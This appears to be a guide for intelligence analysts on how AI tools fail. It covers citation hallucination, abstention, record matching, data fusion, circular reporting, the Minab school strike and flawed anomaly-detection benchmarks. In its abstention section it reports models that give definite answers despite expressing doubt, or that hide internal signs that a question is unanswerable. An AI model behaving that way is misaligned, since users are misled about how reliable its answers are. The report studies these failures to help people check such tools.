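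Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65 per cent of the questions, Westlaw to about 42 per cent and Practical Law to about 20 per cent. Practical Law gave incomplete answers to 62 per cent, many of them refusals, but the answers it did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

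LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers accept this claim only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Some of those documents contradicted the answer. Westlaw's tool several times gave the opposite of what a court had decided, and once attributed the defendant's statement to the court. An intelligence tool would make the same attribution mistake if it presented a source's claim as the agency's own judgement.

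Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. The researchers suspect that the product writes the text first and then removes citations to cases marked as no longer valid. If so, the claims most likely to be false are the hardest to check, so an uncited sentence in an otherwise well-cited answer deserves particular suspicion.

The causes also differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 per cent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, often made with relevant documents available, contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's. Better search would not have fixed most of those. The questions were deliberately hard, and the researchers do not present their figures as everyday error rates.

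Newer models still have this problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models research questions to answer from the web, then retrieved the cited pages and had an AI judge compare them with the claims. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 reached 48 per cent even though all its links worked.

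More searching made the citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the sources stayed on topic, so a long list of relevant sources is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The exact percentages are less certain than the gap between good links and poor support. The judge failed any claim whose support was missing or uncertain, so a failed claim may still be true. The test also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the model didn't mean it to cover them. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions. Other tests gave quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and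 Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent, and another in which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for where such errors enter. They studied three research systems in which separate AI components search, take notes and write, and checked a sample of each component's sentences against the material it had received.

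| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The percentages are shares of sentences with an error. A missing or incomplete citation counts as an error even if the sentence is true. In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in final reports arose at the last step, and about 31 per cent of those were unsupported statements rather than citation mistakes. TrajectoryKit used a much smaller model than the other two. The test covered only 20 research questions, and its automated judge matched human labels for 76 per cent of 50 sentences.

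Despite these limits, analysts can use the finding that summaries of one document were far more reliable than text combined from many. When a conclusion matters, it is safer to ask for a separate summary of each key report and combine them by hand.

There is little direct evidence from intelligence work, even unclassified work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, more than 20 of which named hallucination as a concern. The reviewers found an end-to-end hallucination rate for only one open-source intelligence system. It was 4 per cent, measured under conditions they call favourable and impossible to reproduce.

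### Answering without enough evidence

Sometimes the documents don't settle the question, and the model should abstain (decline to give a definite answer), for example by stating that information is missing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models abstain when they should. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient if the question is which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a line about his train journey from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

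The models declined to answer less often when they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without it and 52 per cent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Some of this drop is welcome, because the text made more questions answerable. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

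When the text was insufficient to answer the questions, the models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of them correctly, partly by guessing and partly from facts learned in training. An analyst can't safely use such an answer even if it is right, because the cited documents don't establish it.

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a broader test of 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked a vital detail, and others rested on a false premise or asked about events after the model's training. Models declined to answer almost every question in one set and almost none in another, and larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning declined 24 per cent less often, on average, than versions without that training. Models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite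 answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable without telling the user.

A carefully written standing instruction made models abstain more often but did not solve the problem. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. An analyst can get a first impression of a tool by asking about a ship that does not exist. Magesh and colleagues did something similar with their fictional judge.

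Even a tool that always abstained when the text was insufficient could still give wrong answers, because text can be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition and still be wrong. For example, an old record that describes a building as a naval facility is sufficient to answer what the building is, even if it has since become a school.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, while a later UN mission reported 157.

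The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Anyone with satellite images could have seen that the school had since been separated from the compound. According to Military Times, Amnesty International found that the school was walled off between 2013 and 2016, and Reuters found that it had its own website. A Washington Post analysis carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and noted a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017.

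At least one American analyst also noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the digital tool that held the note had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites a source who said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes. This may be the same warning or a second one.

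The case fits the "not indexed" explanation, because the 2019 note was not in the target database and no search there could have found it. The case is an analogy. These accounts describe information that existed inside the government but did not reach the people choosing targets, and none describes an analyst typing a question and getting a wrong answer.

The details of what went wrong come mainly from unnamed officials. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an Associated Press reconstruction in July, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released findings. The Pentagon still had not published its inquiry as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

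No published official finding confirms what part AI played. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and outdated data. Bloomberg later reported on the internal inquiry. According to its account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school.

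These accounts are compatible, because people could have left a record out of date, software could have passed it on, and staff could have assumed that the software had checked it. Time was also short, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process, which checks the intelligence behind a target. If Bloomberg's account is right, some users relied on a check that the maker says was not its responsibility.

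### Checking the search

The following checks are inferred from the ways retrieval fails, and the studies above did not test them on intelligence analysts.

The first check is to open the cited original and read the whole document, not just the extract, to find the exact claim, who made it, when, and whether anyone later corrected it. In the Orla example, the reader would find the withdrawal on page four. A reader who doesn't have time to check everything should start with the sentences that support the main conclusion and any that have no citation. This check can't reveal a document that the software never retrieved.

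It helps to ask which collections the software searched and when each was last updated. The answer should come from the system's owner or its search log, because a chatbot may give a plausible list that doesn't match what it searched. For the Minab site, an accurate list would have shown that the search left out the tool holding the 2019 note.

An analyst can also search by keyword for evidence of the opposite conclusion. A question about missile parts tends to bring back passages about missile parts, so asking it again may not help. For the Orla, the analyst could search for the report number together with "withdrawn", "recalled" or "another vessel". For a supposed military building, they could search for "school", "clinic" and "playground", combined with the coordinates and any local names for the site. The search should cover old names and other spellings, and list every match instead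 of the top ten. If it finds nothing, all four explanations in the table above are still possible.

The most informative check is to plant a known document, with the system owner's permission. It should describe an invented ship, carry a clear test label and contain a phrase that appears nowhere else. If a keyword search for the phrase fails, the document is probably not in the index. If that search finds the document but an ordinary question about the ship does not, the fault is in matching or ranking. Moving the decisive line to the last page tests how the system splits documents, and adding 20 similar documents tests its cut-off for results. A user without permission to see the document should get nothing. The owner should delete the test documents afterwards so that later answers don't treat the ship as real. If planting is not allowed, an obscure real report that the analyst already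 knows can serve for some of these tests.

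## Checking how records from different sources were joined

After the software finds records, it joins those that appear to concern the same ship, person or place. Mistakes here are hard to notice because the combined account can be false even when every original record is accurate. The accuracy figures below come from unclassified sanctions lists, company registers and similar data, and the ship examples are invented. The case of the informant Curveball comes from real intelligence work but predates language models.

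### How software matches records

Suppose an agency holds 10,000 ship records. Comparing every pair would mean almost 50 million comparisons, so the software first selects candidate pairs, for example those that share part of a name or an identifying number. If two records of the same ship share neither, the software never compares them. Accuracy scores based only on candidate pairs don't count these missed matches.

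The software then compares the details in each pair:

- **Names** change when people write them in another alphabet. One Arabic ship name can become "Nur al-Bahr" in one port log and "Noor Elbahr" in another. Matching by similar letters or sounds can link the two, but it can also link different ships with common names.
- **Numbers** differ in how long they identify a ship. A registration number normally stays with the hull for life. A radio number usually changes when the ship moves to another country's register, and another vessel may later receive the old one.
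- **Times and places** are comparable only if the sources use the same clock and the same system of coordinates.

Each comparison raises or lowers a score. In the classic statistical method, the size of the change depends on how often true pairs (records of the same ship) and false pairs (records of different ships) agree on that detail. If 95 per cent of true pairs and 30 per cent of false pairs show the same ship type, agreement on type multiplies the odds of a match by only about three. If 90 per cent of true pairs but one false pair in 10,000 share a registration number, agreement on the number multiplies the odds by 9,000.

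The software joins pairs of records that score above a threshold. A low threshold causes more false merges, which combine records of different ships, and a high one causes more false splits, which leave one ship's records separate. If A matches B and B matches C, many systems then put all three in one group, even if A and C look nothing alike.

### False merges, false splits and wrong clocks

Suppose the Nur al-Bahr gave up its radio number in March, and an unrelated freighter now uses it. On 10 October, a port log records the Nur al-Bahr at port A at 10:00, but still lists its old number. At noon, a tracking feed shows the freighter 600 kilometres away. Software that matches by radio number joins the two records, so a single ship seems to have travelled at 300 kilometres an hour. The anomaly detector correctly flags that speed, but neither ship made the journey.

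A clock error can have the same effect even when the records belong together. Suppose a satellite image shows a ship in port at 14:00 local time, which is four hours ahead of UTC, and a tracking feed shows it 80 kilometres away at 14:00 UTC. If the software reads both times as UTC, the ship appears to be in two places at once. It actually had four hours to cover the distance, which requires an ordinary speed of about 11 knots.

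A false split can hide an anomaly. Suppose a ship sends a position at 02:00 under one spelling of its name and the next at 11:00 under another. The nine-hour gap should trigger a rule that flags silences longer than six hours. But if the two spellings are treated as different ships, neither ship's record contains the gap. This error is harder to catch than a false merge because there is no flag to prompt anyone to look.

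### How accurately language models match records

The closest public test to intelligence work uses sanctions lists and related registers. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. Analysts had judged about two-thirds of the pairs individually. The paper scores matchers by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), applied here to proposed matches instead of flags.

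| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based software | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% |

These scores overstate how well the programs performed, because about 77 per cent of the pairs are true matches and a program that always answered "same" would score 87 per cent. A third of the pairs are also easy to get right because they are true matches that software had added automatically. The paper's counts for pairs that were really different are more informative. The rule-based software wrongly joined about 62 per cent of them and GPT-4o about 4 per cent. OpenSanctions had deliberately set a low threshold because it would rather have analysts review extra candidates than miss a match.

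The two approaches also make different mistakes. The rule-based software gave a score of 0.98 to two men on a Pakistani list who shared a name but had different fathers and national identity numbers. Language models more often missed true matches between alphabets, or treated dates one day apart as proof of two different people. Fewer than 4 per cent of the test pairs crossed from the Latin alphabet to another, so an agency that follows Arabic, Persian or Russian names may see more missed matches than the averages suggest. Ships made up only 1 per cent of the pairs, so even poor results on them would barely change the overall score.

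In practice, systems often compare a new record with a group of records they have already joined, and a larger group can make language models more likely to accept the new one. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, gave models between one and 16 verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged with them. When the new record came from a different company with a similar name, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted it in 0.5 per cent of cases with one verified record and 24.5 per cent with 16. The rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from zero to 22 per cent. In six open models, which anyone can download, it rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points.

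The models also accepted more true matches when the groups were larger. Sonnet 5 accepted 71 per cent of them with 16 records, up from 11 per cent with one. But the open models mostly became more likely to accept any proposed match, and only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones.

One false merge also made others more likely. The researchers replaced one of four verified records with a record from a similarly named company. One model then accepted another record from that company 55 per cent of the time, up from 31 per cent, and the rate rose in every open model. For ships, this suggests that a long file deserves more suspicion than analysts might expect, because models may add other ships' records to the file of a well-documented ship.

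The effect of group size did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify a company. A reliable registration number may also prevent the effect in ship records. Where single records were weak evidence, setting the threshold using examples with known answers worked best, while rechecking the groups afterwards did not help.

### When sources disagree

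Even correctly joined records can conflict, and fusion software must then choose which value to report. The simplest method, majority vote, picks the value that most sources give. Reliability weighting starts from the majority value, gives more weight to sources that agree with it, and repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing. The third option is to show a language model all the values and let it choose.

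*Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with four classic methods, including majority vote and a simple form of reliability weighting. The Latent Truth Model (LTM) estimates which values are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. DART rates each source separately by subject, because a source can be good on one and poor on another. The three datasets contained conflicting information about book authors, film directors, and flight times and gates. The table gives F1 scores.

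| Method | Books | Films | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.7% | 58.3% | 78.7% |
| Reliability weighting | 25.0% | 39.4% | 82.1% |
| LTM | 69.6% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| DART | 60.0% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2% | 81.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 73.9% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 80.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini beat every classic method on all three datasets, but the comparison favours it because the table shows only the best result from the 16 prompts the researchers tried on each dataset. The worst prompt scored 37.6 per cent on the books dataset. The other two language models received the prompts that had worked best for GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 22 per cent of the right values with the flight prompt. An agency that changes models therefore needs to test fusion again, even if the new model is generally more capable.

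Part of the language models' advantage on flights probably came from recognising the same time in different formats. Sources used different time zones, and only some used AM and PM or included the date. The classic methods can count these differences in format as disagreements. GPT-4o-mini scored at least 99 per cent on scheduled times, on which sources mostly agreed, but only 83.5 per cent on actual departures. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when sources disagree.

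Majority vote and reliability weighting scored low on books and films because both methods choose a single value, and a book can have several authors. They would also choose only one cargo for a ship that carried two.

Conflicts between documents are harder for language models to resolve. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 test cases with one to three valid answers each, and mixes in irrelevant documents and documents that give a false answer. In one example, sources give different birth years for Michael Jordan because some describe the basketball player and others a professor with the same name. Both years are right, so software that chooses only one has made an entity resolution mistake by treating two people as one.

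A model scored a point only if it gave every valid answer and no false one. The best result, 34.4 per cent, came from a system in which copies of Llama 3.3 each read one document and then debated. The same model scored 32.6 per cent when it read all the documents together. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The number of documents supporting an answer influenced what the models answered. When two answers were valid, models tended to drop the one with fewer documents behind it. In another test, adding up to three documents that promoted the same false answer cut performance by 46 per cent when the model read all the documents together. Reading documents separately reduced the tendency to drop valid answers but did not eliminate the harm from false documents.

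### One source counted as several

Counting documents is especially misleading if some of them repeat others. This is circular reporting, which came up earlier with news coverage of the Chinese ship. In the invented example below, software flags a ship for carrying missile parts and lists five supporting items.

| Item | What it is based on | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Port agent's report | He says that he saw missile parts loaded | Port agent |
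| Partner agency's report | The agent's account | Port agent |
| News article | Officials who read the partner agency's report | Port agent |
| Commercial risk database | The news article | Port agent |
| Satellite image | Crates beside the ship | Satellite |

Five items come from two original sources. The image shows crates but not their contents, so the claim about missile parts comes from only one man. A majority vote would count his claim four times. Weighting sources by reliability could make this worse, because sources that copy one another agree and so appear reliable. Some fusion methods are designed to detect such dependence.

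An analyst can spot the repetition only if the system has kept each item's provenance, meaning where the information came from and how people or software changed it. Fusion can easily lose provenance. The merged record may keep "missile parts" and a count of five but drop the words "according to". Standardising the text also removes clues such as a shared misspelling, and a language model's summary can turn four versions of one story into "multiple reports indicate".

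A 2005 report by the US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction describes a similar mistake made before the Iraq war. An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball claimed that Iraq had mobile plants for producing biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his statements to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service refused to give the agency direct access to him, and the agency did not itself try to establish whether he was truthful.

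In October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment of Iraqi weapons attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball and three others, who had each provided one report. One of the three later took back his statement, and another was a known fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about the fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts began using it again in July. A search tool could repeat this mistake, as in the Orla example.

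The analysts' wording also became more certain. In December 2000, they referred to a single source and wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, still relying on Curveball, they judged that production was continuing. The commission found that a senior CIA officer who heard in 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator gave this little weight because he assumed that other reporting supported the claim.

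Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, a CIA officer said he had warned the agency's director by telephone at about midnight before the speech. The director told the commission that he did not recall it. Software cannot find a spoken warning like this in the data.

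After the invasion, US-led forces captured two trailers. Curveball identified parts in photographs that were similar to those he had described, but he could not independently confirm his own story. Investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA did not withdraw his reporting until May 2004.

Curveball's case is only partly circular reporting, because the three supposed corroborators were other people. But a fusion system that treated each report as a separate source would have made the same error on a larger scale, counting almost 100 reports as support for one man's claim.

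### Agencies that share a model

Agencies can also agree for the wrong reason if they use the same software. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion piece that calls this "synthetic consensus". According to the piece, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services are likely to rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data, so their assessments could look independent while repeating one model's mistake.

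Using another company's model may not provide an independent check, because models may share weaknesses. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, but the matching studies suggest it is plausible. All eight models that Han and colleagues tested, from four developers, accepted more false matches as groups grew. However, the models that Kucuk and colleagues tested got very different results from the same flight prompt, so models do not share every weakness. Agreement between two models is some evidence that a match is correct, but it is weaker than agreement between two people who examined different evidence without seeing each other's conclusions.

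### Deliberate deception

The errors described so far are accidental, but a ship can also deliberately broadcast a false position, and someone who wants to mislead an agency can plant documents where its collectors will find them. A false position can look just like a false merge, because both make one ship appear to be in two places. Planted documents can look like independent confirmation, even though one person wrote them all.

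The accuracy figures above are of little use for such cases. Smith and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate attempts to evade sanctions from what their test measures. Wang and colleagues found that adding a few false documents can do considerable damage, but an experienced deceiver might write more convincing ones. The most useful comparison is with a source that the suspected deceiver does not control, such as an agency's own satellite image.

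Suspecting deception can also become an excuse for ignoring contrary evidence. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile plants used. Analysts speculated that the wall might be temporary and meant to fool American intelligence. They also blamed deception when searches for the plants failed, and according to the commission they seem never to have considered that the plants might not exist. Anyone who suspects deception should be able to name evidence that would show that they are wrong.

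### Counting the sources and undoing the merge

These checks, too, are inferences rather than tested methods.

The first step is to list the original sources behind the flag. For each item, the analyst needs to know who or what made the observation, when, and how it reached the system. A count of reports or a list of report numbers is not enough. Agencies also disguise their informants' identities, so two codenames may refer to one person, and the analyst may have to ask the agencies that collected the reports whether they do.

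The analyst can then count the independent sources for each part of the claim, leaving out exact copies, which add no evidence. In the missile example, two sources place the ship beside crates in port, but only one describes the contents. The analyst can also remove each source in turn and see what evidence is left. A CIA official told the commission that without Curveball, the case for Iraqi biological weapons had one other human source, "but not much more".

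The third check is to undo the merge and look at the records separately, with all times converted to UTC, to see whether the anomaly remains. If one tracking feed shows the impossible speed by itself, a false merge between sources did not cause it, though a faulty receiver or a false broadcast might have. If the anomaly disappears, the merge could still be right, since joining records is sometimes the only way to discover that a ship is broadcasting a false position. To determine whether the records belong together, the analyst should look for a detail that few ships share, such as a registration number, and confirm that it was valid on the date in question.

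To find false splits, the analyst can search for other spellings and earlier names, and for any record that begins near where another ended a few hours earlier. Undoing merges can't reveal these splits.

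## Checking how the anomaly was detected

A flag can mislead even if the software found the right records and joined them correctly. Every detector compares behaviour with a baseline of normal behaviour, which may be out of date or drawn from the wrong ships. The accuracy figures below come from unclassified data such as server logs, spacecraft signals and surveillance video. The points about ships and disloyal employees are inferences from how detectors work, and the worked examples are invented.

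### Four ways a flag arises

Anyone can read a fixed rule, such as the six-hour limit on silence, and predict what it will flag. But the rule flags every ship that meets the condition, whatever the reason, and does not flag one that goes silent for five hours and 50 minutes every night.

A statistical detector scores departures from past behaviour. It typically goes wrong because the past it uses is a poor guide to the present. More elaborate versions use neural networks. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs, neither of which needs examples of known threats. One predicts the next value and scores the prediction error. The other compresses a stretch of data, rebuilds it and scores the difference between the rebuilt data and the original.

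A trained classifier learns from past cases that people have labelled, for instance as smuggling or innocent trade, and finds which features separate the two groups. It tends to miss threats unlike its examples, and it can learn patterns that come only from how people collected those examples. If inspectors searched ships mainly in winter, most known smugglers will have sailed in winter, so the season itself may raise a ship's score. Smugglers who were never caught also appear in the training data as innocent.

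A language model may also flag something as odd while summarising records. The flag may not be based on any rule, comparison period or threshold, and it might not appear if the question were worded differently. The typical error is a plausible-sounding flag that nobody has checked against a baseline.

On the analyst's screen, all four can look the same.

### Calculating a distance score

Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, define one kind of anomaly as a value that differs from the expected value by more than a set limit. The simplest detector takes the average of past values as the expected value, and measures the difference in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of the past values around their average:

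z = |x − m| ÷ s

Here x is the new value, m is the average of the past values and s is their standard deviation. Many detectors flag scores above 3.

Suppose a ship's last eight hourly speeds were 12, 11, 13, 12, 11, 14, 12 and 11 knots. The average is 12. The squared differences from the average are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 4, 0 and 1, which average 1, so the standard deviation is √1, or 1 knot. If the ship now slows to 7 knots, its score is |7 − 12| ÷ 1 = 5, and the detector flags it.

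The score depends heavily on which speeds the detector uses for comparison. If the last of the eight speeds had been 4 knots instead of 11, the average would be 11.1 and the standard deviation 2.8. The same 7 knots would then score only 1.4, so one earlier odd hour would hide the next. If the detector instead compared the ship with others approaching the same harbour, and their average was 7 knots, the score would be zero.

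### Unusual is not the same as threatening

A distance score contains no information about intentions. Gaps in position reports show why that matters. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and a gap in the data has many innocent explanations:

- The ship sailed beyond the range of receivers on shore, and no satellite picked up its signal.
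- So many ships were broadcasting in a crowded strait that their messages overlapped and the satellite could not separate them.
- The transmitter, its aerial or its power supply failed.
- Someone else was jamming radio or satellite navigation signals in the area.
- The captain switched the transmitter off because pirates or hostile forces might use it to find the ship.
- The company that supplies the data had an outage, or the software split one ship's record in two.

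Several of these causes affect many ships at once, so it helps to check nearby ships. If the signals of 30 other ships disappeared in the same hour, the cause is probably a receiver fault or jamming. If only one ship's signal disappeared while those around it kept reporting, the cause is on that ship, though it may still be an innocent one, such as a blown fuse. A ship that reappears where its earlier speed and course would have taken it is also less suspicious than one that reappears far from that point or sits lower in the water.

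Threatening behaviour can also be normal. A weapons part in one container on a scheduled freighter doesn't change the freighter's route, speed or broadcasts, so a detector based on movements can't find it.

A patient adversary can also change what the detector treats as normal. Suppose an employee opened 100, 95, 105, 100, 95, 110, 100 and 95 restricted files in the past eight weeks, for an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The employee then starts stealing files, opening 105 in the first week and five more each week after that. A detector compares every week with the eight before it. By week 20 the employee is opening 200 files a week, but the score has never passed 2.4, because each increase raises both the average and the spread. Once a steady rise has filled all eight weeks of the comparison, the score stays at 1.96 however steep the rise is.

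If the detector had kept the original eight weeks as its baseline, the score would have passed 3 in the fourth week. But an old baseline can also flag honest people whose work has changed.

### When normal changes

Drift is a change over time in what counts as normal, which makes a detector's learned pattern out of date. War can reroute a whole region's shipping within days, and ships may wait for convoys, turn off transmitters or avoid ports they used for years. Weather also changes shipping patterns every season. A new sensor can cause drift even if nobody's behaviour changes. If an agency adds a radar satellite that detects small boats, its data will suddenly show more traffic, although the same boats were there before.

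A modest shift in ordinary conditions can produce many more flags. Suppose the speeds of 10,000 ordinary voyages follow a bell curve, and a detector flags any ship more than three standard deviations slower than average. It will flag about 13. If the storm season then slows every ship by two standard deviations and the detector still uses the old average, it will flag about 1,590 of the next 10,000 voyages, even though none of those ships has changed its purpose.

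Drift can also hide anomalies. A detector trained on wartime data may treat long silences as routine and fail to flag them after the war. Retraining on recent data removes false alarms, but it also makes the detector treat any hostile activity in that data as normal. No update schedule avoids both errors, so an analyst needs to know when the detector was last trained and what was happening at the time.

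Moving a detector to a new place raises the same difficulty. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos write in *TSB-AutoAD* that a model that performs well on one dataset may fail on another. A detector's good result in the Baltic is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the Persian Gulf.

### Why published scores mislead

Researchers usually test detectors on time series, which are values recorded in order, such as hourly speeds. People mark the anomalous readings, and the researchers calculate F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. For years, many researchers applied point adjustment before calculating F1, which credits a detector with finding a whole anomaly if it flags any reading within it.

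The step had a sensible motive because, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains, one alert at any point during an incident might be enough for a timely reaction. But in an example from the same paper, the step raises the F1 score of one unchanged output from 0.32 to 0.85.

Point adjustment also gives random guessing a high score. Suppose 10,000 readings include ten anomalies, each 100 readings long, and a detector flags 3 per cent of all readings at random. About 30 of its 300 flags will fall within anomalies, so precision is 10 per cent, recall is 3 per cent and F1 is about 0.05. But the chance of flagging at least one reading in a given anomaly is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Point adjustment therefore counts about 950 of the 1,000 anomalous readings as detected, against 270 false flags, and F1 rises to about 0.86.

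*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed this on standard test data. With point adjustment, random scores reached an F1 between 0.80 and 0.97, so random guessing could match the best published methods. Without point adjustment, the F1 was between 0.08 and 0.23.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) argued that most of the test series in several popular benchmarks had at least one of four flaws. Some anomalies were trivially easy to spot, some series contained far too many anomalies, and some labels were wrong. In other series, the anomalies clustered near the end, which rewards a detector for flagging the last readings.

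*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) responded with a benchmark called TSB-AD. The researchers reviewed existing datasets by hand and with software, kept 1,070 series and tested 40 detection methods. On series with one signal, more than half of the 12 best methods were statistical, some of them decades old and neglected in earlier comparisons. Neural networks did better when several signals had to be read together. The researchers called the results of an attempt to adapt a language model unsatisfactory.

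The benchmark's website, *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), lists data sources that include web servers, heart monitors, a water treatment plant and a Mars rover, but no ship tracks or intelligence reports. In many of the datasets, between 1 and 10 per cent of readings are anomalous, probably a far higher share than in a stream of mostly innocent voyages.

### Which scores are harder to inflate

Researchers have since replaced point adjustment with other measures. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, July 2026) tested whether random output could still score well on them, comparing it with the best of six real detectors on 250 series. The table gives the share of series on which random output reached at least 90 per cent of that detector's score, depending on how many random attempts a dishonest researcher could choose from.

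| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation-F1 rewards flags that are close in time to an anomaly. The two VUS measures combine results across all thresholds and allow some tolerance at the edges of an anomaly. VUS-ROC compares the number of false flags with the very large number of normal readings, which makes a large number of false flags look small. VUS-PR compares it with the number of all flags, as precision does. AUC-ROC, a related measure, can also overrate a detector. Liu and Paparrizos show an example in which a detector scored 0.97 despite missing two anomalies.

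Lyu's results suggest that random guessing rarely looks skilled in a single test, but it can if the tester picks the best of several runs. The six detectors he used for comparison are older methods, and random output would be less likely to match a stronger set. On only one of his six datasets, a precision-based measure also became easy to inflate after many attempts. A buyer should still ask how many runs a vendor made and prefer a measure such as VUS-PR.

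The choice of measure can change how good a detector looks. *LEARN-TS* (September 2026) presents a detector that uses a small language model and tests it on four standard datasets. The detector scores between 0.72 and 0.81 on affiliation-F1, but only between 0.37 and 0.60 on VUS-PR. Replacing its language model with a newer one changed VUS-PR by no more than about 0.01, so here, as in query translation, the name of the language model is a poor way to judge the product.

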